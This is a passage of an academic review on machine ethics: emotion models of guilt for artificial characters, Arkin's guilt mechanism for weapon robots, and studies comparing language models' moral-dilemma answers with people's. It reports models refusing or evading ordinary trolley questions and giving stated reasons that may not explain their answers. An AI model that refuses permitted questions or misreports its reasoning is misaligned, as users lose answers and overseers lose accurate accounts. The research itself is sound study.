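Under these rules, an Agamemnon who sacrificed Iphigenia would feel self-reproach when she died, even if the sacrifice had scored highest and his priorities had not changed since. This comes close to moral residue, and it is closer to guilt than to regret because the agent represents its own action as violating its values. McConnell, who denies that genuine dilemmas exist, would presumably prefer an agent that felt only distress, which requires a loss but no wrongdoing.

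A working program has produced a feeling of this kind. Battaglino, Damiano and Dias (2014), in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*, added the model to FAtiMA, an existing program for creating emotional characters. Boo and Charlie are both hungry and want Mary's chocolate, and stealing is more likely to work than asking. Boo gives honesty a high priority, so she asks, and feels distress when Mary refuses. Charlie gives honesty a low priority, so he steals the chocolate and feels strong joy and very weak shame. His shame doesn't mean he has changed his mind about the theft. However, Charlie faces a temptation rather than a moral dilemma, because he could have asked without violating any value.

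The definition of remorse is rather odd. In one of the 2013 examples, Max steals Mary's chocolate and feels remorse because she then refuses to have dinner with him. If she had never found out, he would have felt only self-reproach. Most people would say that remorse is about the theft itself, whether or not the thief suffers for it.

The formulas for the strength of these emotions are also inconsistent. The model divides expected self-reproach by the effort a plan requires while the agent is deciding, but multiplies self-reproach by that effort once the agent has acted. An agent planning a laborious betrayal would therefore underestimate its later self-reproach. People often mispredict their feelings too, but probably not for this reason.

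Self-reproach has little effect on what the agent does next, because the agent chooses plans by the emotions it expects, not by those it already has. Battaglino and colleagues left it to later work to make emotions fade or develop into a lasting mood. The model can represent amends, however, because the agent keeps trying to restore a value for as long as it remains violated. A designer could add an action, such as an apology, that restores the value violated by breaking a promise. An agent that had broken a promise for a good reason would then try to apologise, much as Ross thought a person should. But its rules would make it feel proud afterwards for restoring a value that it had itself violated.

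### Guilt in robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a form of guilt that does affect a machine's later behaviour. He developed it for autonomous weapons, as an addition to what he calls an ethical governor. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a component between the software that decides to fire and the weapon. It first checks whether the attack would break any prohibition taken from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking religious buildings. If it would, the robot holds its fire. If not, the governor checks whether the robot's orders require an attack, then looks for the weapon and aim most likely to neutralise the target with the least damage to anything else.

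The governor avoids dilemmas by ranking its rules. If the robot has orders to attack a target beside a temple, the prohibition automatically overrides the order, and the robot reports the problem and makes a new plan. The order doesn't compete with the prohibition, so nothing in the governor corresponds to being torn between them.

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype of the component that handles guilt. According to *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), a post on the machine ethics blog Moral Machines, Arkin also considered remorse, compassion and shame, but chose guilt because it can condemn specific behaviour. Arkin's short paper *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that the adaptor uses a mathematical model of guilt by the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck. The adaptor responds to unexpectedly high battle damage by changing the robot's behaviour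 to make a recurrence less likely. Arkin had demonstrated it only in simulation.

According to Barker's blog post *Robotic Guilt*, which is based on a New York Times report, the program compares the expected destruction from a weapon with the destruction that occurred. If the difference is large enough, guilt reaches a threshold and the robot stops using the weapon.

Suppose the robot expects a missile to destroy one building and it destroys four. On Barker's description, the gap produces guilt, and the robot may stop using such missiles. Now suppose the robot expects to destroy four buildings, the governor classes this as proportionate, and the missile destroys four. The robot feels no guilt, because the result matched its expectation. A human officer might be haunted by this second strike, because she knew how much it would destroy and ordered it anyway. Arkin's mechanism seems a sensible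 way to correct mistakes, but it produces no moral residue when the robot has made no mistake.

Regret, as defined in machine learning, has the same limitation. It is the difference between the value of the best available option and the value of the one the agent took. By the utilities in the table, an Agamemnon who spared his daughter would have a regret of 1.34 − (−1.34) = 2.68. One who killed her would have a regret of zero, so the measure doesn't capture the moral residue that remains even after the agent takes the best option.

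An agent could reproach itself for violating a value, as in the character model, even if it had predicted everything correctly, and this guilt could affect its later behaviour, as in Arkin's model. Arkin's robot responds to guilt by avoiding the weapon, but an agent that made the right choice should be willing to make it again. Its guilt should instead lead it to help the people it harmed.

### Do people expect the same emotions?

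In *A Character Model with Moral Emotions*, Battaglino and Damiano (2014) tested whether people would attribute the same actions and emotions to a character as the model did. On a website, 42 Italian volunteers read three stories, each with a picture ranking the main character's values. They had to imagine that they were in an acting class, choose one of two actions as the character, and select the emotions that would go with it.

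- Wallace's cousin Charlie wants to take one of their uncle's prize roses for his girlfriend, and asks Wallace for the key to the nursery. Wallace values loyalty to Charlie (8.5) above honesty (7). The model hands over the key.
- Tom lost his post as head of the school newspaper because a bully, Pier, spread lies about him. He now finds proof that Pier cheated in a test. Tom values justice (8.5) above pity (7.5). The model takes revenge.
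- Mark can become a judge in New York or go to Italy with his wife and baby. He values happiness above family. The model stays in New York.

Overall, 81% of participants chose the model's action. Agreement rose from 29 of the 42 in Wallace's story to nearly everyone in Mark's. The website showed participants the model's answer after each story and gave them a score for matching it, so they may have been learning to match its answers. Because everyone read the stories in the same order, the effect of learning can't be separated from differences between the stories. Battaglino and Damiano recommend using a random order in future.

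Anyone who picked the value at the top of the picture would also have matched the model every time. The result is therefore some evidence that people can follow a character's priorities, particularly as their own rankings of the values made no significant difference. It does not support the model's distinctive claim that values lead to the choice through emotions.

The emotions that participants selected are a better test. The table shows how many chose each emotion, and whether the model had generated it.

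| Emotion | Wallace | Tom | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7% | 21%, generated | 45%, generated |
| Distress | 9% | 7% | 31%, generated |
| Shame | 47%, generated | 14%, generated | 26%, generated |
| Pride | 26% | 26%, generated | 9% |
| Remorse | 23% | 8% | 23%, generated |

The figures for Tom include only participants who chose revenge. Participants selected joy and distress, which depend on personal goals, more often for stories where the model generated them. Their choices of moral emotions matched the model less well. They selected pride as often for Wallace as for Tom, though the model generated it for Tom and not for Wallace. Remorse was as common for Wallace as for Mark, though the model generated it only for Mark. Few participants thought Tom would be ashamed of his revenge.

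In their explanations, some participants said that Wallace would be proud of helping a friend or of being loyal to his uncle. The 2014 model failed to generate this pride because it does so only when a character restores a value that is already at stake, not when he protects one from a threat. The 2012 version would probably have done better, because it gave Agamemnon pride for keeping Iphigenia alive when only his own plan threatened her.

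Others said that Wallace would feel remorse for betraying his uncle. The model generates remorse only when a personal goal fails, and Wallace had none. Battaglino and Damiano suggest that people also have a general goal of not violating their own standards. Such a goal would explain the answers, but adding it to the model would turn every case of self-reproach into remorse. Battaglino and Damiano conclude that participants' expectations matched the model's predictions. That seems fair for the actions but too generous for the moral emotions.

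In *Modeling Emotion Understanding in Stories*, Ceccaldi, Battaglino and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 13 people with traumatic brain injuries and 11 without. They expected the two groups to select different moral emotions, but found no significant differences. On average, the uninjured participants chose the model's action in two of the three stories, compared with the one and a half expected from guessing. Three of the 11 thought Wallace would feel shame, and three thought he would feel remorse. The researchers take the study as further support for the model, but the groups were too small to show much either way.

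### Moral emotions and believability

A character's emotions can make it more believable even if most people would predict different ones. Battaglino and Damiano (2014), in *Narrative Scenarios as a Testbed for Moral Agents*, had 20 people read scenes from *Hamlet*, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Thérèse Raquin* and *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. Each scene came with a list of the characters' emotions. The first group saw only emotions related to goals, such as joy and distress, and the second also saw moral emotions. In the *Hamlet* scene, the first group read that Hamlet felt distress when Ophelia lied to him, while the second read that he also felt reproach and anger.

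Participants found the lists with moral emotions significantly more believable when the four scenes were combined, but only *Hamlet* and *Monte Cristo* showed a significant difference on their own. The combined test also treats each person's four ratings as if they came from four people, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Battaglino and Damiano say in their discussion that the study did not confirm their hypothesis about believability, although their conclusion is more optimistic. The lists with moral emotions were also longer, so participants may have preferred them because they gave a fuller description, regardless of the kind of emotion added.

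Headleand (2016), in *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, tested behaviour instead of lists of words. He made videos of simulated crowds fleeing a threat, with injured people among them. The agents in each video leaned towards self-interest, altruism or the good of the group. He recorded each type with and without a component that simulated changing emotional states, and 51 people rated the videos.

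Viewers could tell which principle the agents followed about equally well in both versions, 66% of the time with emotional states and 65% without. But they rated the agents with emotional states about 17% more believable on average. Some described the agents without emotional states as robotic, and one called their behaviour "too purposeful". Another comment said of the emotional versions that "they take time to make a decision". Only 11 people left comments, so these are at most a hint that signs of hesitation make an agent more believable.

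An agent can show signs of inner conflict without having any. One viewer said that an agent which had started towards an injured person "changed his mind and left him so he could escape". Headleand had noticed similar behaviour while adjusting the agents that favoured the good of the group. These agents went to help only while the group's emotional state was poor and their own was good. When that was no longer true, an agent already on its way to help could turn back for the exit, which looked like a person abandoning a duty.

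## How closely do language models match people's responses to dilemmas?

Most of the models described so far need a person to turn a story into input for a program, such as a list of features, a causal diagram or a ranking of values. A language model takes the story itself and writes an answer. Nobody has given it a rule against using people as means or a weight for a child's life, although training may have produced something that works like either.

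Training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. In the second, called fine-tuning, developers adjust it to answer like a helpful assistant. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* that people wrote sample conversations for OpenAI's ChatGPT, playing both user and assistant, while Anthropic has its model Claude criticise and revise its own answers using a set of written principles. Developers also commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

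If someone asks the finished model whether it is permissible to push the man off the footbridge, the model calculates a probability for each way of continuing the text. If "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 0.7, the model will answer yes about three times in ten. A researcher who asks only once will probably see a no, and can't tell whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.99.

Some earlier researchers trained models specifically to make moral judgments. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one such model, Delphi, was trained on 1.75 million human judgments and could answer dilemmas in ways many people found intuitive. Most of the judgments came from educated crowd workers in the United States, so there is little reason to expect Delphi's answers to match those of people elsewhere. More recent studies mostly test general-purpose chatbots.

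### Agreement with the majority

Current models usually give the answer that most people give. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared several models with two rounds of human votes on 100 dilemmas, labelled System 1 and System 2 after the psychological terms for quick and deliberate thinking. The models agreed with between 62% and 88% of the System 1 votes, whereas guessing between two options would match about half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 79% of the System 1 votes and 76% of the System 2 votes. When the prompt also stated the consequences of each option, Claude's decision changed in 16 of the 100 dilemmas but its agreement with the System 1 votes fell only to 77%, so a fairly stable overall rate can hide many changes in individual answers.

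Barabadi and colleagues gave 12 scenarios to two older models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their answers with those of 1,675 bilingual Iranians in earlier studies. In one scenario, a hospital director can take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Just over half of the participants accepted this, and so did both models. When removing the son would not save the five, both participants and models rejected it. Like most participants, both models also refused to keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a résumé or push the man off the footbridge.

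The models were less willing than many participants to endorse direct harm for a good cause. In one scenario, a criminal has abducted several children, and torturing him might reveal where they are. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated the torture 1 and Claude rated it 2, while about four in ten of the people who read the scenario in English rated the torture 5 or higher. The models also differed from each other in a scenario where rebels will kill a company's staff unless the respondent sacrifices one employee. ChatGPT and 60 per cent of participants gave doing nothing the lowest rating, but Claude gave it a neutral 4.

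These results may not hold for later versions. Barabadi and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 made the same choices as its predecessor only 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 71%.

A model could agree with people about familiar stories without responding to the facts that influence people's judgments. Fränken and colleagues tested this with their generated stories, which vary those facts. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, the same 80 items as their human participants. Both models gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means to the good outcome, and when it was avoidable. As with people, it made no clear difference whether the agent acted or failed to intervene. These results are better evidence of sensitivity to reasons than a high rate of agreement, because each pair of stories differs in only one respect.

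The models did less well at judging intentions. Their ratings of whether the agent intended the harm correlated only weakly with people's, and the two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.30. Fränken and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation, since the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. People's judgments of intention and permissibility were also more closely connected than the models' were. The models may therefore have roughly matched people's permissibility ratings while relying less on intention than people did.

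Results for the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas are similar. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. But *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found a "pronounced mismatch" between people and an OpenAI GPT model on the trolley problem and similar conflicts.

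### Reproducing disagreement

A model that always gives the majority's answer can misrepresent what people think. If 70% of people would swerve, a model that answers "swerve" every time leaves out the other 30%. Takemoto found a tendency of this kind: the models' preferences usually pointed in the same direction as people's but were more uncompromising. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the models' preferences as almost deterministic and people's as graded.

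Asking a model the same question many times shows how extreme this can be. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked each of four OpenAI models about the switch and footbridge cases, 100 times per case. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. The other two, o3-mini and o3, date from 2025 and are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. The table compares how often the models and the participants in two surveys accepted the sacrifice.

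| Respondents | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| People (Awad and colleagues) | 81% | 51% |
| People (Hauser and colleagues) | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 71% |
| o3 | 94% | 43% |

The two surveys' questions differed slightly from Himmelreich's, so small differences in the results mean little. But even in the survey where people were closest to unanimous about each case, 11% dissented, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. The reasoning models' answers varied more on the footbridge case, although o3 also refused to answer 30% of the time.

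An answer that varies from one request to the next does not reproduce human disagreement either. A person who would push the man probably holds related views, and Kim and colleagues' model relied on such connections. When o3 answers yes 43 times in 100, the result gives no evidence that the yes answers reflect one moral outlook and the rest another. To test for this, a researcher would have to ask the model about many dilemmas in a single conversation and compare the patterns in its answers with those of individual people.

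Barabadi and colleagues asked people about using a comatose patient's organs to save five others. Of those who answered in Persian, 31% gave this the lowest rating and 18% the highest. ChatGPT-4 rated it 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it 2. The tables report each model's rating as "100%", and their entries for the footbridge and everyday dilemmas show that this means one answer out of one. The study therefore doesn't show how much the models' answers vary, but two answers cannot represent a population this divided.

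Fine-tuning may partly explain the lack of variation. As The Decoder reported, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues found that most models they tested were unsure what to do in ambiguous moral scenarios, but GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had clear preferences and largely agreed with each other. The researchers attributed this agreement to fine-tuning on human preferences. This could happen because raters who prefer confident answers would make a model more confident even if they disagreed about the dilemmas.

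Forcing a model to pick an option can also exaggerate a mild preference. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas. He first had each model rate both options in a dilemma on numerical scales. The difference between the two ratings gives its stance, θ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model favours causing harm or breaking a rule for the greater good. Leaving aside any effect of wording, he then describes the chance that the model will choose that option as:

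P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/*s*))

Here *s* measures how gradually a model's answer changes as its stance changes. Suppose two models have the same mild stance of 0.2, but *s* is 0.3 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first model chooses the harmful option 66% of the time, and the second does so 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the choices would think the second model held a much stronger view. This suggests that researchers who want to compare a model's opinions with people's should collect ratings as well as choices, though Huang did not set out to compare his models with people.

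### Reversed questions

In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You could be asked either whether you would leave the call to help or whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. Someone who answers no to the first question should answer yes to the second, but many language models answer no to both.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In nine dilemmas about self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In 13 dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting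 meant breaking a rule. People also have this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, but it was stronger in the models.

If the question is always whether to act, an omission bias looks the same as a preference for the word "no". In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "no" sometimes meant acting. The omission bias remained, and most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. Both biases appeared again in a third study with 491 participants, which used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. The "no" bias is a clear failure of sensitivity to reasons, because rewording the question can change the answer even though the facts are the same.

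The last study traced the biases to fine-tuning. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning did not. Neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Raters usually compare answers to the same question, not to differently worded versions of it. A cautious "no" may look sensible each time, so their ratings would not expose the inconsistency. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it is good evidence that the text people write is not the source of the biases.

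The omission bias fits poorly with the ratings that Barabadi and colleagues collected, since the two models they tested usually rated inaction as immoral. The models in the two studies were of roughly the same generation, so the difference may be due to the question format. Cheung and colleagues asked for a decision or advice, whereas most of the scenarios in which Barabadi and colleagues' models rated inaction as immoral required a separate rating of each option. A model can rate every option as immoral and still answer no when asked whether to take one of them.

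### Separating the verdict from the wording

Huang worked out a way to measure how much of a yes-or-no answer comes from the wording. Take a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model favours the sacrifice when "yes" expresses that view, as in "Do you approve?", and *p*₋ the probability when "no" expresses it, as in "Do you oppose it?" Then:

Lean = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

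Bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

If a model answers no 90% of the time to both questions, *p*₊ is 0.1 and *p*₋ is 0.9. Its lean is 0, so it favours neither option, and its bias is −0.8, close to the extreme of −1. A consistent model would have a bias of 0 whether or not it favoured the sacrifice.

The order of the options also matters, so Huang switched that too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91, when "yes" came first. He attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed much more consistent, with a bias of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied what each letter stood for, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 whether the question was about approving or opposing, which the usual test of reversing the question would have missed.

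Across 1.35 million requests, all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. Most of the results depend on the same 18 dilemmas, so the evidence is weaker than the number of requests suggests. Huang also measured many biases without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Newer models were not consistently less biased, although Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases.

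When Huang asked for numerical ratings in the same experiment and varied the scale and wording, the models' stances typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. He also let the models write their decisions freely and had another model classify them. These decisions agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. This gives some reason for optimism, since the models seem to have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a forced yes or no can obscure.

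In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Findings that depend on one set of labels do need to be repeated, but the paper's conclusion seems too sweeping, because an unreliable format is not evidence that a model has no stable judgment to measure.

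### Other wordings, languages and roles

Using a single prompt can also make models appear to differ in moral outlook when they don't. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent each of two dilemmas 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early reasoning model. On the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On the footbridge case, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Pfeffer et al. concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

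Himmelreich repeated an earlier study whose prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", using that prompt and three variations. On the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt 14% of the time, and the rate was the same when "No" came before "Yes" in the instructions. It answered yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the case, and 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". Most of its other responses to the original prompt were refusals or evasions, so the 14% figure isn't evidence that GPT-4o objected to pulling the lever.

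Himmelreich thinks the models refused because a request for advice sets off a safety response. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that described the case apparently still asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered yes every time. The refusals seem to have come from asking for advice about a case that the prompt named but didn't describe, since changing either part removed them. The results for the footbridge case fit the original conclusion better. With a full description, the two reasoning models often accepted the push and the other two never did. However, GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible 92% of the time in the version that asked whether it was.

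The same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the original switch prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he could not confirm this.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' judgments match people's well in some languages and badly in others, and that giving a model a persona shifts its judgments further. Not all of this variation is necessarily a fault. In the data that Barabadi and colleagues used, 65% of people who answered in Persian refused to have lunch with a judge to win his favour in a court case, compared with 52% of those who answered in English. A model that predicted people's answers well would reproduce this difference, even though the lunch is equally corrupt in either language.

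### What models say they would do

People do not always do what they consider right, especially when a friend or relative is involved. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) investigated whether language models represent this gap. In its dilemmas, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud and must decide whether to report it. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a close relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered one of three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?"

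All six models nearly always answered that reporting the culprit was right, with a median rate above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, particularly when the culprit was close to them. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers that resembled their judgments of what was right rather than their predictions about people. In one case, where a best friend had broken into a house to steal valuables, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him because of the harm and the need for justice, but that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

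The study suggests that models can represent how loyalty influences people without loyalty influencing the models' own stated choices. It is less clear whether their predictions are accurate, since the comparison with human judgments was a pilot with only four annotators. The study describes the gap between the models' predictions and their own stated choices as an inconsistency, but it would be one only if the models also claimed to choose as most people do. A person could sincerely say, "I would report him, though most people wouldn't."

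A model's answer can also depend on whether it is asked if an act is permissible or what to do. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini whether pushing the man was permissible, it answered yes 92% of the time, but it never answered yes when he described the case and asked "Should I push?" The two results are consistent because an act may be permissible without being what someone should do. Measuring a model's judgments of permissibility therefore does not establish what it would advise.

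None of these experiments let a model act; the models only answered the question "Do you report it?", with no consequences for anybody. To find out what a model does, researchers could give it access to a company's accounts and email, let it come across signs of fraud while it worked on something else, and see whether it alerted anyone. They would also have to ask the same model beforehand, in a separate conversation, what it would do in that case, and compare its answer with its behaviour. Until they do, a model's claim that it would report a friend is weak evidence that it would.

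### Scoring the reasons

Researchers have also begun to score the explanations that models give for their answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). *MoReBench* uses another language model, GPT-oss-120b, to determine which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

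Suppose that the criteria for the roommate case were as follows:

- Recognises that the roommate may be in danger (+3)
- Considers what leaving would cost the other people on the call (+2)
- Suggests explaining the absence to them (+1)
- Recommends lying to them (−3)

The weights add up to 9, ignoring the minus sign. A response gets credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. One that meets the first and third and doesn't recommend lying earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 points, or 78%. If it also recommended lying, it would earn 44%. (The formula printed in the paper would reward a response for recommending lying, but this contradicts the accompanying explanation and is presumably a slip.)

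The verdict is not supposed to affect the score. To check this, the designers had experts write careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Even experts who were trying to reason well fell far short of meeting all the criteria, which gives context for the models' results.

The 14 models tested, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best at avoiding harmful recommendations, satisfying 81% of those criteria on average. They did worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on each other, satisfying 48%. (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but the figures in its table average 47.9%.) Helpfulness scores ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 71% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 32%, often losing points because it recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of a specific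 course of action.

A second set of 150 cases tested whether models could reason within an assigned moral theory. The models scored highest with Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, at about 65% each, and lower with Aristotle's virtue ethics, at 58%. A model that can't follow an unfamiliar theory when instructed to will probably also do poorly at representing a person who reasons that way.

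The scores depend partly on how much a model writes. In several model families, the smallest model did best, apparently because it wrote out steps that larger ones left unstated. Correcting for length partly reversed this ranking. The judging model also makes mistakes, but when its designers checked it against expert labels, it was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, the best alternative, which is much more expensive.

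### Reasons and causes

Even a perfect score would show only that the text contains good reasons, not that those reasons produced the answer. The whistleblower study prompted models to write the answer first and then the reason. Language models write in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning models may have reasoned before answering, but the written reason need not match that earlier reasoning.

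*MoReBench* mostly scores the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its final response. This text is better evidence of what causes the model's responses, but it is still uncertain evidence. For models like GPT-5, developers usually release only a summary of it. Models whose intermediate reasoning scored well tended to score well on their final responses, but the correlation was a moderate 0.47 after correcting for length and only 0.21 without the correction. With so few models, even the 0.47 correlation could be due to chance.

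The reason a language model gives for an answer may not explain that answer, and the same is true of people. Most participants in Hauser and colleagues' study could not give a reason that accounted for their pattern of judgments. With a language model, however, researchers can easily test whether a stated reason matters. If a model's answer is not to push the man because he has not consented, a researcher can rewrite the story so that he asks to be pushed, and run both versions a hundred times. If the answers to the new version reject pushing him just as often but now cite the value of life, consent probably had little to do with the first answer.

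### Memorised dilemmas

The switch and footbridge cases appear in many articles, textbooks and jokes, often with the usual verdicts. A model trained on this material could repeat the verdicts without working anything out, which makes some older successes hard to interpret. For example, *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. But the dilemmas came from Greene's well-known work, so both the dilemmas and the finding may have been in the models' training data.

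Himmelreich's original prompt named the trolley problem without saying how many people were on the tracks, so the model had to recall the details from its training. Describing the case supplies those details, but the model could still recognise it. A better test uses stories written after the model was trained. Fränken and colleagues generated 50 scenarios, and the models' success with a selection of them is evidence that they had learned something more general than the trolley verdicts. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which might have made them easier for it, but Claude 2.1 gave a similar pattern of answers.

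New stories can still contain familiar clues. The stories in which the harm was a means used the phrase "as a means to", which philosophers often use when condemning such harm. A model could respond to the phrase without following the causes in the story. Later models may also learn from stories that have been published, so *MoReBench* plans to keep half of its 1,000 scenarios private.

Researchers can also change a famous case so that the usual answer no longer makes sense. If the trolley's brakes work and it will stop before it reaches the five, nobody should divert it, and a model that still recommends pulling the lever is probably answering from memory. One of Himmelreich's additional prompts similarly reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the switch case, so that "Yes" meant leaving the five to die. GPT-4o-mini still answered "Yes". A general habit of saying yes can't easily explain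 this, because the same model answered no to most versions of the footbridge case. It seems to have learned that the answer to the trolley problem is "Yes" and to have given that answer without accounting for the reversal.

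## Do people find an artificial agent's reaction credible?

People who put a dilemma to a language model usually see only its answer. They cannot tell whether the model derived it or reproduced it from training data, and they may find it convincing in either case. To study what people find credible, researchers have asked them to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a moral judgment, to rate such judgments, and to say how much blame a machine deserves for its choice.

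### The Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version limited to moral questions. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that a machine that passed this Moral Turing Test would count as morally intelligent by some definitions.

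A machine could also fail the test by giving better answers than people do. If the human respondent excuses a friend's theft and the machine does not, the judge may identify the machine by its higher standards. Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's. This standard can be low, because the person may have poor judgment. If the judge considers the answers only as a whole, a machine could also pass by doing better on ninety-nine minor questions, even if it recommended a massacre on the hundredth.

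Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz opposed the Moral Turing Test in 2016, arguing that it rewards imitation and hides how the machine reached its answers. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning others could verify. Their worry about imitation seems justified. In *A moral Turing test*, people's guesses about who had written a justification depended partly on its length, typing errors and use of "I", all of which a programmer could adjust without improving the machine's moral reasoning.

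The comparative version rewards imitation less, since typing errors do not make an answer more moral, but the judge still sees only the answers. A defender of the test can reply that we also trust colleagues with hard decisions based on what they have done and the reasons they give, without inspecting their brains. Verifying the process is not enough either. A theorem prover could apply the doctrine of double effect without error, with every step checked by experts, and still forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, which most people allow, so someone would still have to decide whether its verdicts were acceptable.

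I think this reply succeeds if judges can choose the questions. A judge who suspects a machine is reciting a familiar verdict could change the facts of the case and ask again. But most experiments give judges a few finished passages and don't let them ask questions. These experiments can show whether people believe or approve of what they read, but not whether the machine is sensitive to reasons.

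### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified form of both versions with 286 American adults, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Half the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, one passage came from a philosophy student and the other from GPT-4. The researchers used the best student passages from a class of 68, but took GPT-4's first answer each time. They limited the length of GPT-4's answers and removed phrases like "In my opinion" from both sources.

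At first, participants didn't know that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they said which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities. The two authors did not differ significantly in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed.

The preferences for GPT-4 were consistent but not very strong. Each participant's score was the number of pairs in which they favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which they favoured the student, so the highest possible score was ten. The average was 1.2 for virtue, 2.1 for agreement and 3.0 for intelligence. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but many participants must have preferred the student's passage in several pairs.

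The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven times in ten, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have given it away. If so, participants should have identified GPT-4 more easily on moral offences, where they preferred its passages more strongly than on breaches of convention. They were slightly worse on moral offences, at about 70% compared with 73%, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

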